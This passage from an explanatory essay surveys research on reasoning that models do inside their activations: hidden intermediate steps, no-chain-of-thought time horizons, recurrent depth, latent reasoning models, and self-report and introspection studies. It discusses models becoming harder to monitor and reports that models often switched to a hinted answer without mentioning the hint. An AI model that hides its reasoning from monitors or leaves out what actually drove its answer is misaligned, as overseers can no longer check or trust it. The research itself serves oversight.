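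The two-step questions also turned out differently in Qwen. Swapping the intermediate concept seemed at first to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. This fits another explanation, which Nanda illustrates with the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model could arrive at Paris by combining a general sense of Frenchness with the idea of a capital city in parallel, without first working out "France". Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, where the intermediate swap worked better in the expected layers. In Qwen, the questions may have been too easy to require two steps. The 70% success rate is therefore good evidence about the Claude models and these questions, but models don't always answer such questions in two steps.

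Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and Nanda's group also found that these appeared in the lens when a sentence was ambiguous, as in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Steering the model away from these tokens made it more likely to miss puns and other wordplay. The finding is preliminary, but it suggests that a model can represent a task it has yet to do, in addition to a result it has reached.

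### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

The lens shows 21 once the model has computed it, but reveals little about how the model added the numbers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues studied such calculations neuron by neuron in several open models, including Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models used neither the schoolbook method nor memorised answers. Individual neurons responded to simple patterns, such as a number or a result within a certain range, and each neuron made the answers that fitted its pattern more likely.

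When a model adds 47 and 38, for example, one neuron might favour every answer between 80 and 89, and another every answer that ends in 5. Only 85 gets support from both. Neither neuron has calculated the sum, and it doesn't matter which acts first. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics" and found that it explained most of the models' accuracy on such problems.

Later work found more structure in this bag of rules of thumb. Each of Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for adding 36 and 59 has several stages. Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to examine one feature that responds to sums ending in 95. It takes in two patterns, one for numbers ending in 5 and one for numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and makes answers ending in 95 more likely and competing answers less likely. The feature combines two partial answers into a more exact one, which a single rule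 of thumb can't do. The model computes the partial answers in parallel, but it has to combine them afterward.

### Counting along a curve

The character count that Claude uses to break lines is absent from the J-space, but researchers have found it elsewhere. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, an Anthropic study from October 2025, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. The number of characters in the line so far corresponds to a point on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the activation. The point for 40 characters is closer to the point for 41 than to the point for 60. Individual features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, so a list of active features breaks the single quantity described by the curve into many small pieces.

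The model has to compare this count with the line width to find out how much room is left. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other positions, rotate one curve relative to another so that the two line up when the count is near the limit. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a more precise estimate than any one head could. The model then combines the remaining space with the length of the next word. It represents the two in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes it easy to separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

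If a line is 50 characters wide and the model has used 44, 6 are left, so an 8-letter word has to go on the next line. Haiku has internal counterparts to all of these quantities. The researchers also found sequences of characters that disrupted the count and led to misplaced line breaks, so the model was using the count. The computation is a series of steps, although each result is a position on a curve and many components contribute to it.

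### Looking ahead in chess

A chess program usually looks ahead by trying out moves one after another. The neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, can also suggest a move in a single forward pass, without this search. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network still considers future moves when it does this. Like a language model, the network is a transformer, but it processes the squares of the board instead of words.

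They focused on positions where one line of play was clearly best. A simple probe could predict the network's own next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. Using patching, they found that the squares involved in that later move had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. They also found attention heads that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A player would explain the choice by saying, "I go here, they reply there, and then I take the rook." In the network, information about taking the rook can help decide the first move, much as Claude's planned rhyme helped decide the word before it.

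A 2025 follow-up by Diogo Cruz found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that it considered alternative lines of play as well as the best one. How much it looked ahead varied greatly between positions. The network's intermediate results therefore include future moves, but a single line of play would not fully explain its choice. Look-ahead should be easiest to find in positions with one clearly best line.

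### Whether the rest is holistic

The two-step questions and the calculation that ends in 49 mainly support the first of the three meanings of "non-sequential", because the model reaches intermediate results in order without writing them down. The rules of thumb in arithmetic are good evidence of parallel reasoning, and the alternative lines in chess are weaker evidence of it. The counting study shows a distributed representation, in which many features together represent one number. But people can state that number and say what the model does with it, so the study doesn't support the stronger claim that no part of the computation represents anything on its own.

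What happens in the 90% or more of the activation outside the J-space is harder to say. That figure measures variation in activations, not their effect on a particular answer, so it doesn't mean that 90% of the reasoning happens there. Much of this activity can also be described clearly. When Gurnee and colleagues used a substitute model to divide activations into features, at most about 15% of the features in any layer belonged to the J-space, excluding those that simply produce the next word. Many of the others tracked details that nobody would mention in an explanation but that aren't holistic, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the variable in a programming loop.

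Line breaking is the clearest example of a process that researchers have analyzed even though it does not appear in the J-space. The two studies used different generations of Claude, so the mechanism may differ in detail in the newer models. But failing to find a count with the lens is poor evidence that a model has none.

Other parts remain unexplained. When the researchers traced which concepts led to 49, most of the influence on the answer passed through the rest of the activation, which can't be named with the lens. Some of this remainder may consist of rules of thumb like those Nikankin and colleagues found, and some may depend on so many parts at once that no short description works. None of these studies reports the test for strong holism, which would compare carefully chosen divisions of the remainder with arbitrary ones. When researchers have closely examined particular tasks outside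 the J-space, such as line breaks and two-digit sums, they have found parts they could describe, so "not yet decomposed" is the better-supported description for now. It may not hold for everything, because researchers tend to study small tasks where they already know what an intermediate result would look like.

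## How much reasoning models now do without writing it down

Researchers have traced only short unwritten calculations inside Claude, such as the three results that lead to 49. Models can now solve much longer problems without writing anything down, though researchers know far less about how they do it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. In December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without any written working, competition maths problems that take strong students about 40 minutes. No model it had tested before got past problems that take them about 6 minutes. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技,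 explains that both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, not of how long the model takes.

### How to measure reasoning that leaves no text

Researchers call such a figure a time horizon. They collect problems, estimate how long each would take a person, and tell the model to answer immediately. They then fit a curve to the results. The success rate usually falls as the problems get longer, and the horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. A common choice of curve is

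success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and k sets how steeply the success rate falls. When t equals h, the success rate is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026; "CoT" stands for chain of thought) describes a separate test in which researchers told Astra to give its answer as the first token of its reply. In one fit, the horizon h is 18.7 minutes and k is about 0.55. On this curve, Astra succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a person a minute and a half, and on 34% of those that take an hour. So a horizon of 19 minutes doesn't mean Astra can reliably do tasks that take a person 19 minutes.

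The estimate also depends on what the researchers assume about tasks they didn't have. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of their 37 benchmarks, and few tasks were long enough for it to fail consistently. The curve fitted to the 31 benchmarks with short answers gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks on which Astra's results hardly varied, they got 9.2 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon lies between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

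One reader asked what evidence justified the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, so it would be surprising if it could do a day's work without writing down its reasoning. This reply is sensible, but it means the upper end of the range comes largely from an assumption.

### Long for a person, short for a model

The horizon varies widely between kinds of task. In the same test, Astra's was about 24 minutes on competition maths, about 90 seconds on sudoku, and about 15 seconds on KenKen, a similar puzzle in which groups of cells have to reach a given total.

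This may be because problems take people a long time for different reasons. A competition problem may take a student 40 minutes because the right idea is hard to see, even though the calculation that follows is short. A model that recognises the type of problem can skip most of the search. Recognising the type helps less with a KenKen puzzle, where each number filled in limits the next and a wrong guess may not show until several moves later. The time a person needs is therefore a poor measure of serial depth.

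Other results from the test fit this explanation. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups, where each result determines the next lookup. Ten dependent steps are few compared with the number of layers in a large model. Adding 500 counting tokens as filler after the question raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. Fixed filler only adds room for parallel work, so a lack of such room seems to have partly limited Astra on these problems.

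### Whether Astra had seen the problems before

AISI's first figures for Astra appeared in September 2026 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which describes the model's abilities and risks. AISI estimated Astra's horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that contamination, the presence of the test problems or close variants in the training data, might have inflated Astra's estimate by letting the model remember answers without working them out.

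A modest amount of contamination could greatly increase a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model can solve 30% of 40-minute problems on its own and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of them. It remembers 30% and solves 30% of the remaining 70%, so it gets 51% right. Its measured horizon would then be about 40 minutes, even though it fails 70% of the 40-minute problems that are new to it.

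However, contamination could explain the whole increase from Sol to Astra only if it were much worse in Astra, or if Astra remembered far more of what it had read. The wider set of tasks shows that Astra's ability isn't confined to maths, but those benchmarks are public too, so contamination could have affected these results. OpenAI also reports from its own tests that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Some of these tasks require an immediate numerical answer, so the model can't put its working elsewhere in its reply. The size of the increase is uncertain, but contamination is unlikely to account for all of it.

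### What happens in ordinary use

OpenAI doesn't currently plan to let customers switch Astra's written reasoning off completely. When it is on, Astra tends to write less than Sol at the same setting, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing before it answers. OpenAI concludes that Astra seems both to need written reasoning less and to be less likely to produce it, a distinction Korbak and colleagues also drew.

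A shorter chain of thought doesn't by itself show that reasoning has moved into the activations. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that a more capable model may simply make fewer mistakes and go back over its work less often. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, but few people would conclude that Sol must be doing the extra reasoning in its activations. The tests without written reasoning are better evidence because the model has to do all its reasoning in its activations.

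### Why the ability grows

A model's ability to reason silently can improve even if companies don't train for it. Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models reason better without writing when their base model, the version trained only to predict text, has a lower perplexity. Some changes to a model's architecture also helped.

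Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 1/2 at one position and 1/8 at another, the geometric mean of the two is 1/4 (the square root of 1/2 × 1/8), and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among four equally likely tokens each time.

The link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning is to be expected, because a base model has to predict each token in one forward pass and human writing leaves out many steps. A textbook may go straight from an equation to its solution, and a detective story may name the murderer without repeating the clues. To predict such words well, a model has to work out what the writer left unsaid.

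In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer draganover collects further evidence that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and asks all the leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models. The correlation alone can't show how much of the effect comes from better prediction and how much from other changes between generations of models, such as their size. But if the link holds, every improvement in predicting text will also let models leave more of their reasoning unwritten.

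### Running the same layers twice

Recurrent depth is one architectural change that could help a model reason without writing its reasoning down. The model runs the same layers several times in one forward pass. Raschka explains this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026. The activation passes through the model's 22 layers, as it would in any transformer, then returns to layer 1 and passes through all 22 again, for a total of 44 layer applications.

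The 23rd application uses the same connection strengths as the first, but it works on an activation that has already been through the whole stack. This lets the early layers use a result from the last layer without the model writing any text. The longest chain of operations is therefore as long as in a model with 44 different layers. Storing only 22 layers saves memory but not computing time, since the model still runs all 44 applications.

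Other models repeat their layers more often. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, for 192 layer applications. Huginn, a 2025 research model, has two layers at the start, four in the middle and two at the end, and the user chooses how many times the middle four repeat. With 32 repetitions, it makes 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer applications. Huginn stopped improving after about eight repetitions on a test of common-sense sentence completion, but kept improving with more on programming and grade-school maths.

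This fits another 2025 study that Raschka describes, in which repeating layers hardly changed how much information a model could memorise but improved its answers to multi-step maths problems. The extra passes give a model more opportunity to use the facts it has stored, without adding space for more.

If each repetition carried out one step, researchers might be able to read the steps in order. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues looked for this in Huginn by tracking when the intermediate and final results of arithmetic problems became readable. They found little evidence of an orderly sequence, and what they could read depended heavily on which repeated layer they examined and which lens they used. This is weak evidence that Huginn has no steps, because the lenses may have been unsuited to a model built this way.

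### What OpenAI has said about Astra

Shortly before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. OpenAI had not confirmed the report when Raschka wrote about it in September, but Raschka thought it was highly likely to be true. In December, draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" built this way.

In response to this report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, in a statement that Raschka quotes. This would be true if Astra ran a stack as deep as GPT-4's twice, if it had up to twice as many ordinary layers, or if it had no more ordinary layers than GPT-4. Pachocki also said that monitoring models through their chain of thought is becoming less dependable "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

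In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain why Astra has more control than earlier models over what its chain of thought contains. Controlling a chain of thought is a different ability from reasoning without one, although OpenAI found that the two had increased together. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some architectural changes do improve unwritten reasoning. These statements are consistent, but we can't tell from them whether Astra repeats its layers or how much it would gain from doing so.

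If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, its depth has grown much less than its time horizon, which is roughly seven to nine times as long as those AISI gave for earlier models. This suggests that most of the improvement comes from using the layers better, and Raschka also mainly credits better training methods and data. But the comparison is rough, because minutes and layers measure different things, and a small increase in depth can make a large difference on some tasks, as Merrill and Sabharwal's experiments with shuffles showed.

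Companies have a reason to use recurrent depth even if they don't care about unwritten reasoning. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka also summarises, compared models with and without repeated layers that use the same amount of computation per token. It estimates that the models with repeated layers need about 7 to 18% less training computation to predict text equally well.

### Thinking in activations

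A model with recurrent depth still has to produce a token at the end of each forward pass, whereas a latent reasoning model can run several passes without producing any words.

The best-known example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Hao and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). Coconut feeds its last activation back in at the first layer instead of turning it into a token. Hao and colleagues call an activation used this way a continuous thought. After a set number of continuous thoughts, the model goes back to writing words.

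Coconut first trains a model on problems with written solutions. It then replaces the first step of each solution with one or two continuous thoughts. Once the model has adjusted, it replaces the second step as well, and so on. The continuous thoughts are trained only to help the model predict the remaining text, which by the end is just the answer.

In CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the same model works through each training problem twice, once with written steps and once with six continuous thoughts. Training pushes the two versions to have activations as similar as possible at the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer. If the written steps lead to 51, the continuous thoughts should leave the model in nearly the same state, ready to answer 51.

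With GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, CODI solved 43.7% of grade-school maths problems, compared with 44.1% when GPT-2 was trained to write out its steps. With a larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, CODI solved 55.6%, compared with 61.6% with written steps. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and CODI runs through them once for each of its six thoughts and once more to begin the answer, which makes 84 layers in a row with no readable text in between.

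Some designs combine words and activations. In the full-bandwidth transformer, an August 2026 proposal that Raschka describes, the model still writes every token but also passes its last activation to the next forward pass. In a one-billion-parameter base model, this shortened the written reasoning on a maths test without making the answers less accurate. The effect disappeared after the researchers also trained the model to follow instructions.

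### One thought, several paths

A written step commits the model to a particular word, while a continuous thought may be able to keep several possibilities open. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu et al., 2025) shows how this could work for finding a route through a network of one-way roads.

Suppose roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, from C to E, and from E to G. The question is whether someone starting at A can reach G or H. A model that writes its steps has to choose where to go first. If it writes "A to B, B to D", it reaches a dead end and has to go back and try C.

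A continuous thought can hold all the places reached so far. If each letter stands for that place's own list of numbers, the thoughts are:

- after one step: (A + B + C) / √3
- after two steps: (A + B + C + D + E) / √5
- after three steps: (A + B + C + D + E + G) / √6

Dividing by the square root keeps the thoughts the same length. At each step, the attention layer finds every road that starts at a place already in the thought and adds the place where that road ends. After the third step, the model compares the thought with G and H. If the lists for different places are perpendicular and have length 1, the match is 1/√6, or about 0.41, for G and zero for H, so the answer is G.

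Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve such problems in this way. It needs no more thoughts than there are roads on the longest of the shortest routes between pairs of places. The best known method for fixed-depth transformers that write out their steps takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of places. Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model on the task and found that its thoughts came to resemble those of the transformer in their proof, although they had not explicitly trained it to follow several routes at once.

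This is a very clear case of parallel reasoning, because a single activation follows every route at the same time. It isn't holistic, though, because anyone who knows the lists of numbers could report the second thought as "you can get to B, C, D and E within two steps", and the next thought builds on it. The method also suits this problem unusually well, because the model needs only a growing set of reachable places and doesn't have to store how it got to each one. In a problem where different routes led to conclusions that had to stay separate, adding them together could mix them up.

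### Whether the thoughts are needed

Hao and colleagues' original results are often cited in favour of parallel search. On puzzles that resemble the road problem, GPT-2 did much better with continuous thoughts than with written steps. But they also tested versions that went through the same gradual training without having any continuous thoughts, and these did almost as well:

| How GPT-2 learned to answer | Grade-school maths | Route-finding puzzles |
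|---|---|---|
| With written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Immediately, without the gradual training | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| With continuous thoughts (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| With the gradual training but nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| With the gradual training and fixed filler in place of the deleted steps | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On the puzzles, nearly all the improvement came from the gradual training. A model without continuous thoughts solved 95.5% of them, and it can't have done so by searching several routes in such thoughts. On maths, continuous thoughts raised the score by about ten percentage points compared with filler, but written steps worked better still.

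*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (April 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two leading latent reasoning models. On logic tests, the models could almost always give the same answers without their continuous thoughts. A researcher who decoded those thoughts might therefore be describing something that had no influence on the answer. Although a continuous thought can hold many paths at once, these results give little reason to think that trained models usually depend on this ability.

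### Reading the thoughts

Liang and Pan (February 2026) wanted a task on which they would know every intermediate result in advance. They trained CODI to work through a list of numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on with the rule

s(t) = s(t−1) × x(t) + 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50

starting from s(1) = x(1). With the numbers 3, 4 and 7, the first result is 3. The second is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The third is 13 × 7 + 1 = 92, which leaves a remainder of 42, so the answer is 42.

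When the chain had only two or three steps, the model worked much as a person would on paper. Liang and Pan found all the intermediate results in the continuous thoughts, while the last number in the list reached the answer by a separate, more direct route. In the example, the thoughts would supply the 13, and the model would combine it with the 7 only when it was about to answer.

In longer chains they found only the last one or two intermediate results. The model may have stopped reasoning in steps and guessed. Another possibility is that it reasoned soundly but in an unexpected order, by merging two steps into one. For example, multiplying by 4 and adding 1, then multiplying by 7 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 28 and adding 8. Starting from 3, this gives 3 × 28 + 8 = 92, and so 42 again, without producing 13.

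Sometimes the early results don't matter. If the last two numbers are 5 and 10, the answer is (5s + 1) × 10 + 1 = 50s + 11, and the remainder is 11 whatever s was. A model could learn to ignore the beginning of the list in such cases. Liang and Pan also found that the partial method could fail when they made the training harder, which suggests the model had learned something less dependable than the full procedure.

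*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* covers more ordinary problems. When the model needed its continuous thoughts and answered correctly, the researchers could decode the steps of a reference solution 65 to 93% of the time, depending on the model and the test. They also developed a way to search the thoughts for a solution without knowing the reference in advance, and to check that it was valid. This worked for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

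These are high rates for models that nobody trained to make their thoughts readable. But both Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, Coconut by replacing them step by step and CODI by imitating their effect, so it is not very surprising that they often arrive at the same intermediate results. A model that developed its continuous thoughts only by trial and error, without human solutions, might use very different ones.

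### What a successful decoding proves

One paper from June 2026 reconstructs written steps from the continuous thoughts of latent reasoning models, which suggests that the thoughts are a kind of compressed text. But another paper from that month finds the same patterns in control models, so the patterns may have little to do with latent reasoning.

Both results can be correct. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 already determine that the second result is 13, so a powerful enough decoder or probe could compute the 13 from traces of the question. If the decoder recovers the steps almost as often from a control model, latent reasoning explains little of its success.

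Replacing an intermediate value is a better test of whether the model uses it than decoding it. If the 13 in the example is an intermediate result, replacing it with 14 should change the answer to 14 × 7 + 1 = 99, which leaves a remainder of 49. A model that represented 13 without using it would still answer 42. Liang and Pan used patching to follow intermediate results to the answer, so their findings on short chains are less exposed to this problem than findings from decoding alone. For the same reason, the 65 to 93% in the April paper is best read as the share of cases in which the expected steps can be recovered. The share in which the model used all of them may be lower.

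### Whether hard reasoning still has to be written

The theorems about depth still hold, but more problems now fall within the limit they set. When Korbak and colleagues described the view in 2025, it was reasonable to hope that any task difficult enough to worry about would also require written reasoning. Astra can now solve, without writing anything down, many problems that take a good student most of an hour, so a problem that is hard for people may no longer be hard enough to require written reasoning from a model.

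For longer problems, Astra apparently still has to do some of its reasoning where others can see it. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra had to solve a maths problem while also doing a programming task. The researchers chose problems that Astra normally needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them, but a second model that saw everything Astra wrote and did could always tell that it was working on a maths problem.

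Latent reasoning models challenge the argument from depth more fundamentally, because they replace the text it relies on. Models therefore need to write only under one kind of design, and a company could choose another. The published examples so far are small, and they do no better on maths than models that write out their steps. That may be partly why the leading companies still rely on written reasoning, but that could change.

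Where continuous thoughts affect the answer, researchers can often find ordinary intermediate results in them, which supports the view that the steps happen inside the network. The long chains that Liang and Pan studied are the best place to look for reasoning that doesn't proceed in steps, because most of the expected intermediate results were missing there. Researchers would have to rule out merged and skipped steps before calling what remains holistic.

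Users of an ordinary model can't tell from a question's difficulty whether the model needed the reasoning it wrote. A developer can find out by asking many similar questions with written reasoning switched off. If a model diagnoses patients just as accurately without its chain of thought, it could have reached those diagnoses entirely in its activations and may not have relied on the text.

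## Whether the process can be put truthfully into words

When a model has reasoned without writing anything down, people can get an account of its reasoning by asking it or by using a tool that translates its activations into text. Both kinds of account usually read well, which makes it hard to tell a true one from an invented one.

### Reasons people give for their own choices

Psychologists found this problem in people long before language models existed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings on a table. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

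In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and then named a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning the pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide is the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

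Nisbett and Wilson think that people in such cases work out a plausible reason and report that, rather than looking back at how they decided. Nisbett and Bellows tested this idea with a job application in which they varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at her interview. Readers rated the applicant and estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such details would affect someone's judgment. The two groups gave very similar answers. Both were right about the ratings of intelligence, but the readers' estimates had little or no relation to the real effects on how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed.

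People can report an influence correctly without having observed it in themselves. Under Nisbett and Wilson's stricter standard, a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who knows the general situation. This standard suits language models because they were trained on so many human explanations that they can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

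The experiments don't show that people are always wrong about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would be mistaken, and they concede that some of the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A reanalysis of the job application study, using different statistics, found evidence that the readers had some access to their own judgements. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking test covers the causes of a decision and not the decision process. A shopper might correctly report having compared the knit of two pairs and still not know why the last pair seemed better. Someone can also ask a model what influenced its answer or how it worked the answer out, and the model might be able to answer only one of these questions.

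### Hints that go unmentioned

Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models report what influences their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switches to that answer when the hint is added, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

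Young then ran a similar test on 12 open models with 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

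Young also classified the same cases in a different way. A program looked for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and a panel of three models judged whatever the program didn't recognise. The two methods often disagreed:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the program and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
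| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Much of the disagreement probably arises because Sonnet had to decide whether the written reasoning relied on the hint, while the program accepted any mention of it. A model that mentions the professor's opinion, appears to set it aside and then argues for the same answer would pass the program's test but fail Sonnet's.

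DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that DeepSeek may have updated the model, and that the judges used different criteria. Some changes of answer may also have been coincidences, leaving the model nothing to acknowledge. A model's reasoning therefore has no single rate of faithfulness, but in every version of the test, models sometimes changed their answer because of a hint and didn't mention it.

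The final answers left out much more. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of their answers to the user did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Someone who reads only the answer may therefore miss information that the model included in its chain of thought.

These experiments show that written reasoning can omit an influence on the answer. They don't count against the view that models have to write out long calculations, because following a hint takes very little computation. The newest models Young tested date from early 2026, so current models may behave differently.

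### Noticing a planted concept

A model's reports about its own activations are usually hard to check because nobody knows for certain what the activations contain. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) addressed this by adding a known pattern to them. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

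At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In successful trials it reported noticing something before it had written anything related to the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. The injections also didn't make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no" to. Because the prompt gave no clue to which trials had an injection, an outsider could only have guessed. By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the successful reports are a modest case of self-knowledge.

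Even so, only parts of these reports are trustworthy. When Lindsey injected a pattern for text in capital letters, the model correctly connected it with shouting, but it also described the pattern as "overly intense", which the experiment could not confirm. In another test, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind and then inserted "bread" as its reply. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for having thought of it. Its judgement that it had meant to say "bread" depended on its earlier activations, as a genuine self-report should, but the reason it gave had no more basis than the reasons people gave for choosing the stockings on the right.

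Models can also detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, a model wrote that no concept had been injected, while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection inside the network, though these signs weakened in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found that models detect injections best when they answer in the role of the trained assistant, and concluded that the later stages of training largely bring out this ability. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no access to a state, and more training might improve its reports.

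### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers have tried this in several ways. The simplest is to train a model on Lindsey's task. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to report injected concepts and could then name some that had not appeared in its training, such as "volcano".

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report how heavily they weigh different considerations. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people. One of them, Macbeth, chose between apartments that differed in five ways, including size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth always chose the apartment with the higher weighted total. The models saw his choices but not the weights.

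The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose as imaginary people, such as Macbeth, would. They then calculated the weights behind the models' choices and asked the models, in separate conversations, to report them. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Versions of the models without this training, used to represent outside observers, also guessed the weights, with correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlation for the other half rose to about 0.75.

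These results suggest that training can make reports substantially more accurate. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models produced those reports by introspection. Training a model to prefer high ceilings could also teach it to describe itself as preferring them, without giving it any access to how it makes the choice.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) took correct explanations from experiments on a model's internals. In one task, they added a hint to a question and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer, and to what. The copy was completely right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% before training. A Llama model of similar size with the same training was completely right 58.1% of the time. In a harder task, both models predicted how patching Qwen's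 internal activations would change its output. Qwen was completely right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

The comparison with Llama is close to Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test, and Qwen passed it on both tasks. But Qwen may have an easier method than introspection, since a copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would answer without a hint by answering the question without the hint. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about earlier work on models that predict their own behaviour. This method seems less likely to explain the patching results, because the copy would have to imitate an experiment on its own layers. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods whenever much depends on them.

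### Turning an activation into text and back

The alternative to asking the model is to translate its activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had to solve the problem that nobody can supply correct translations to learn from. They judge a description by whether another model can use it to rebuild the activation. The method works as follows:

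1. The researchers run the model they want to study on some text and save one activation, usually from about two-thirds of the way through its layers.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
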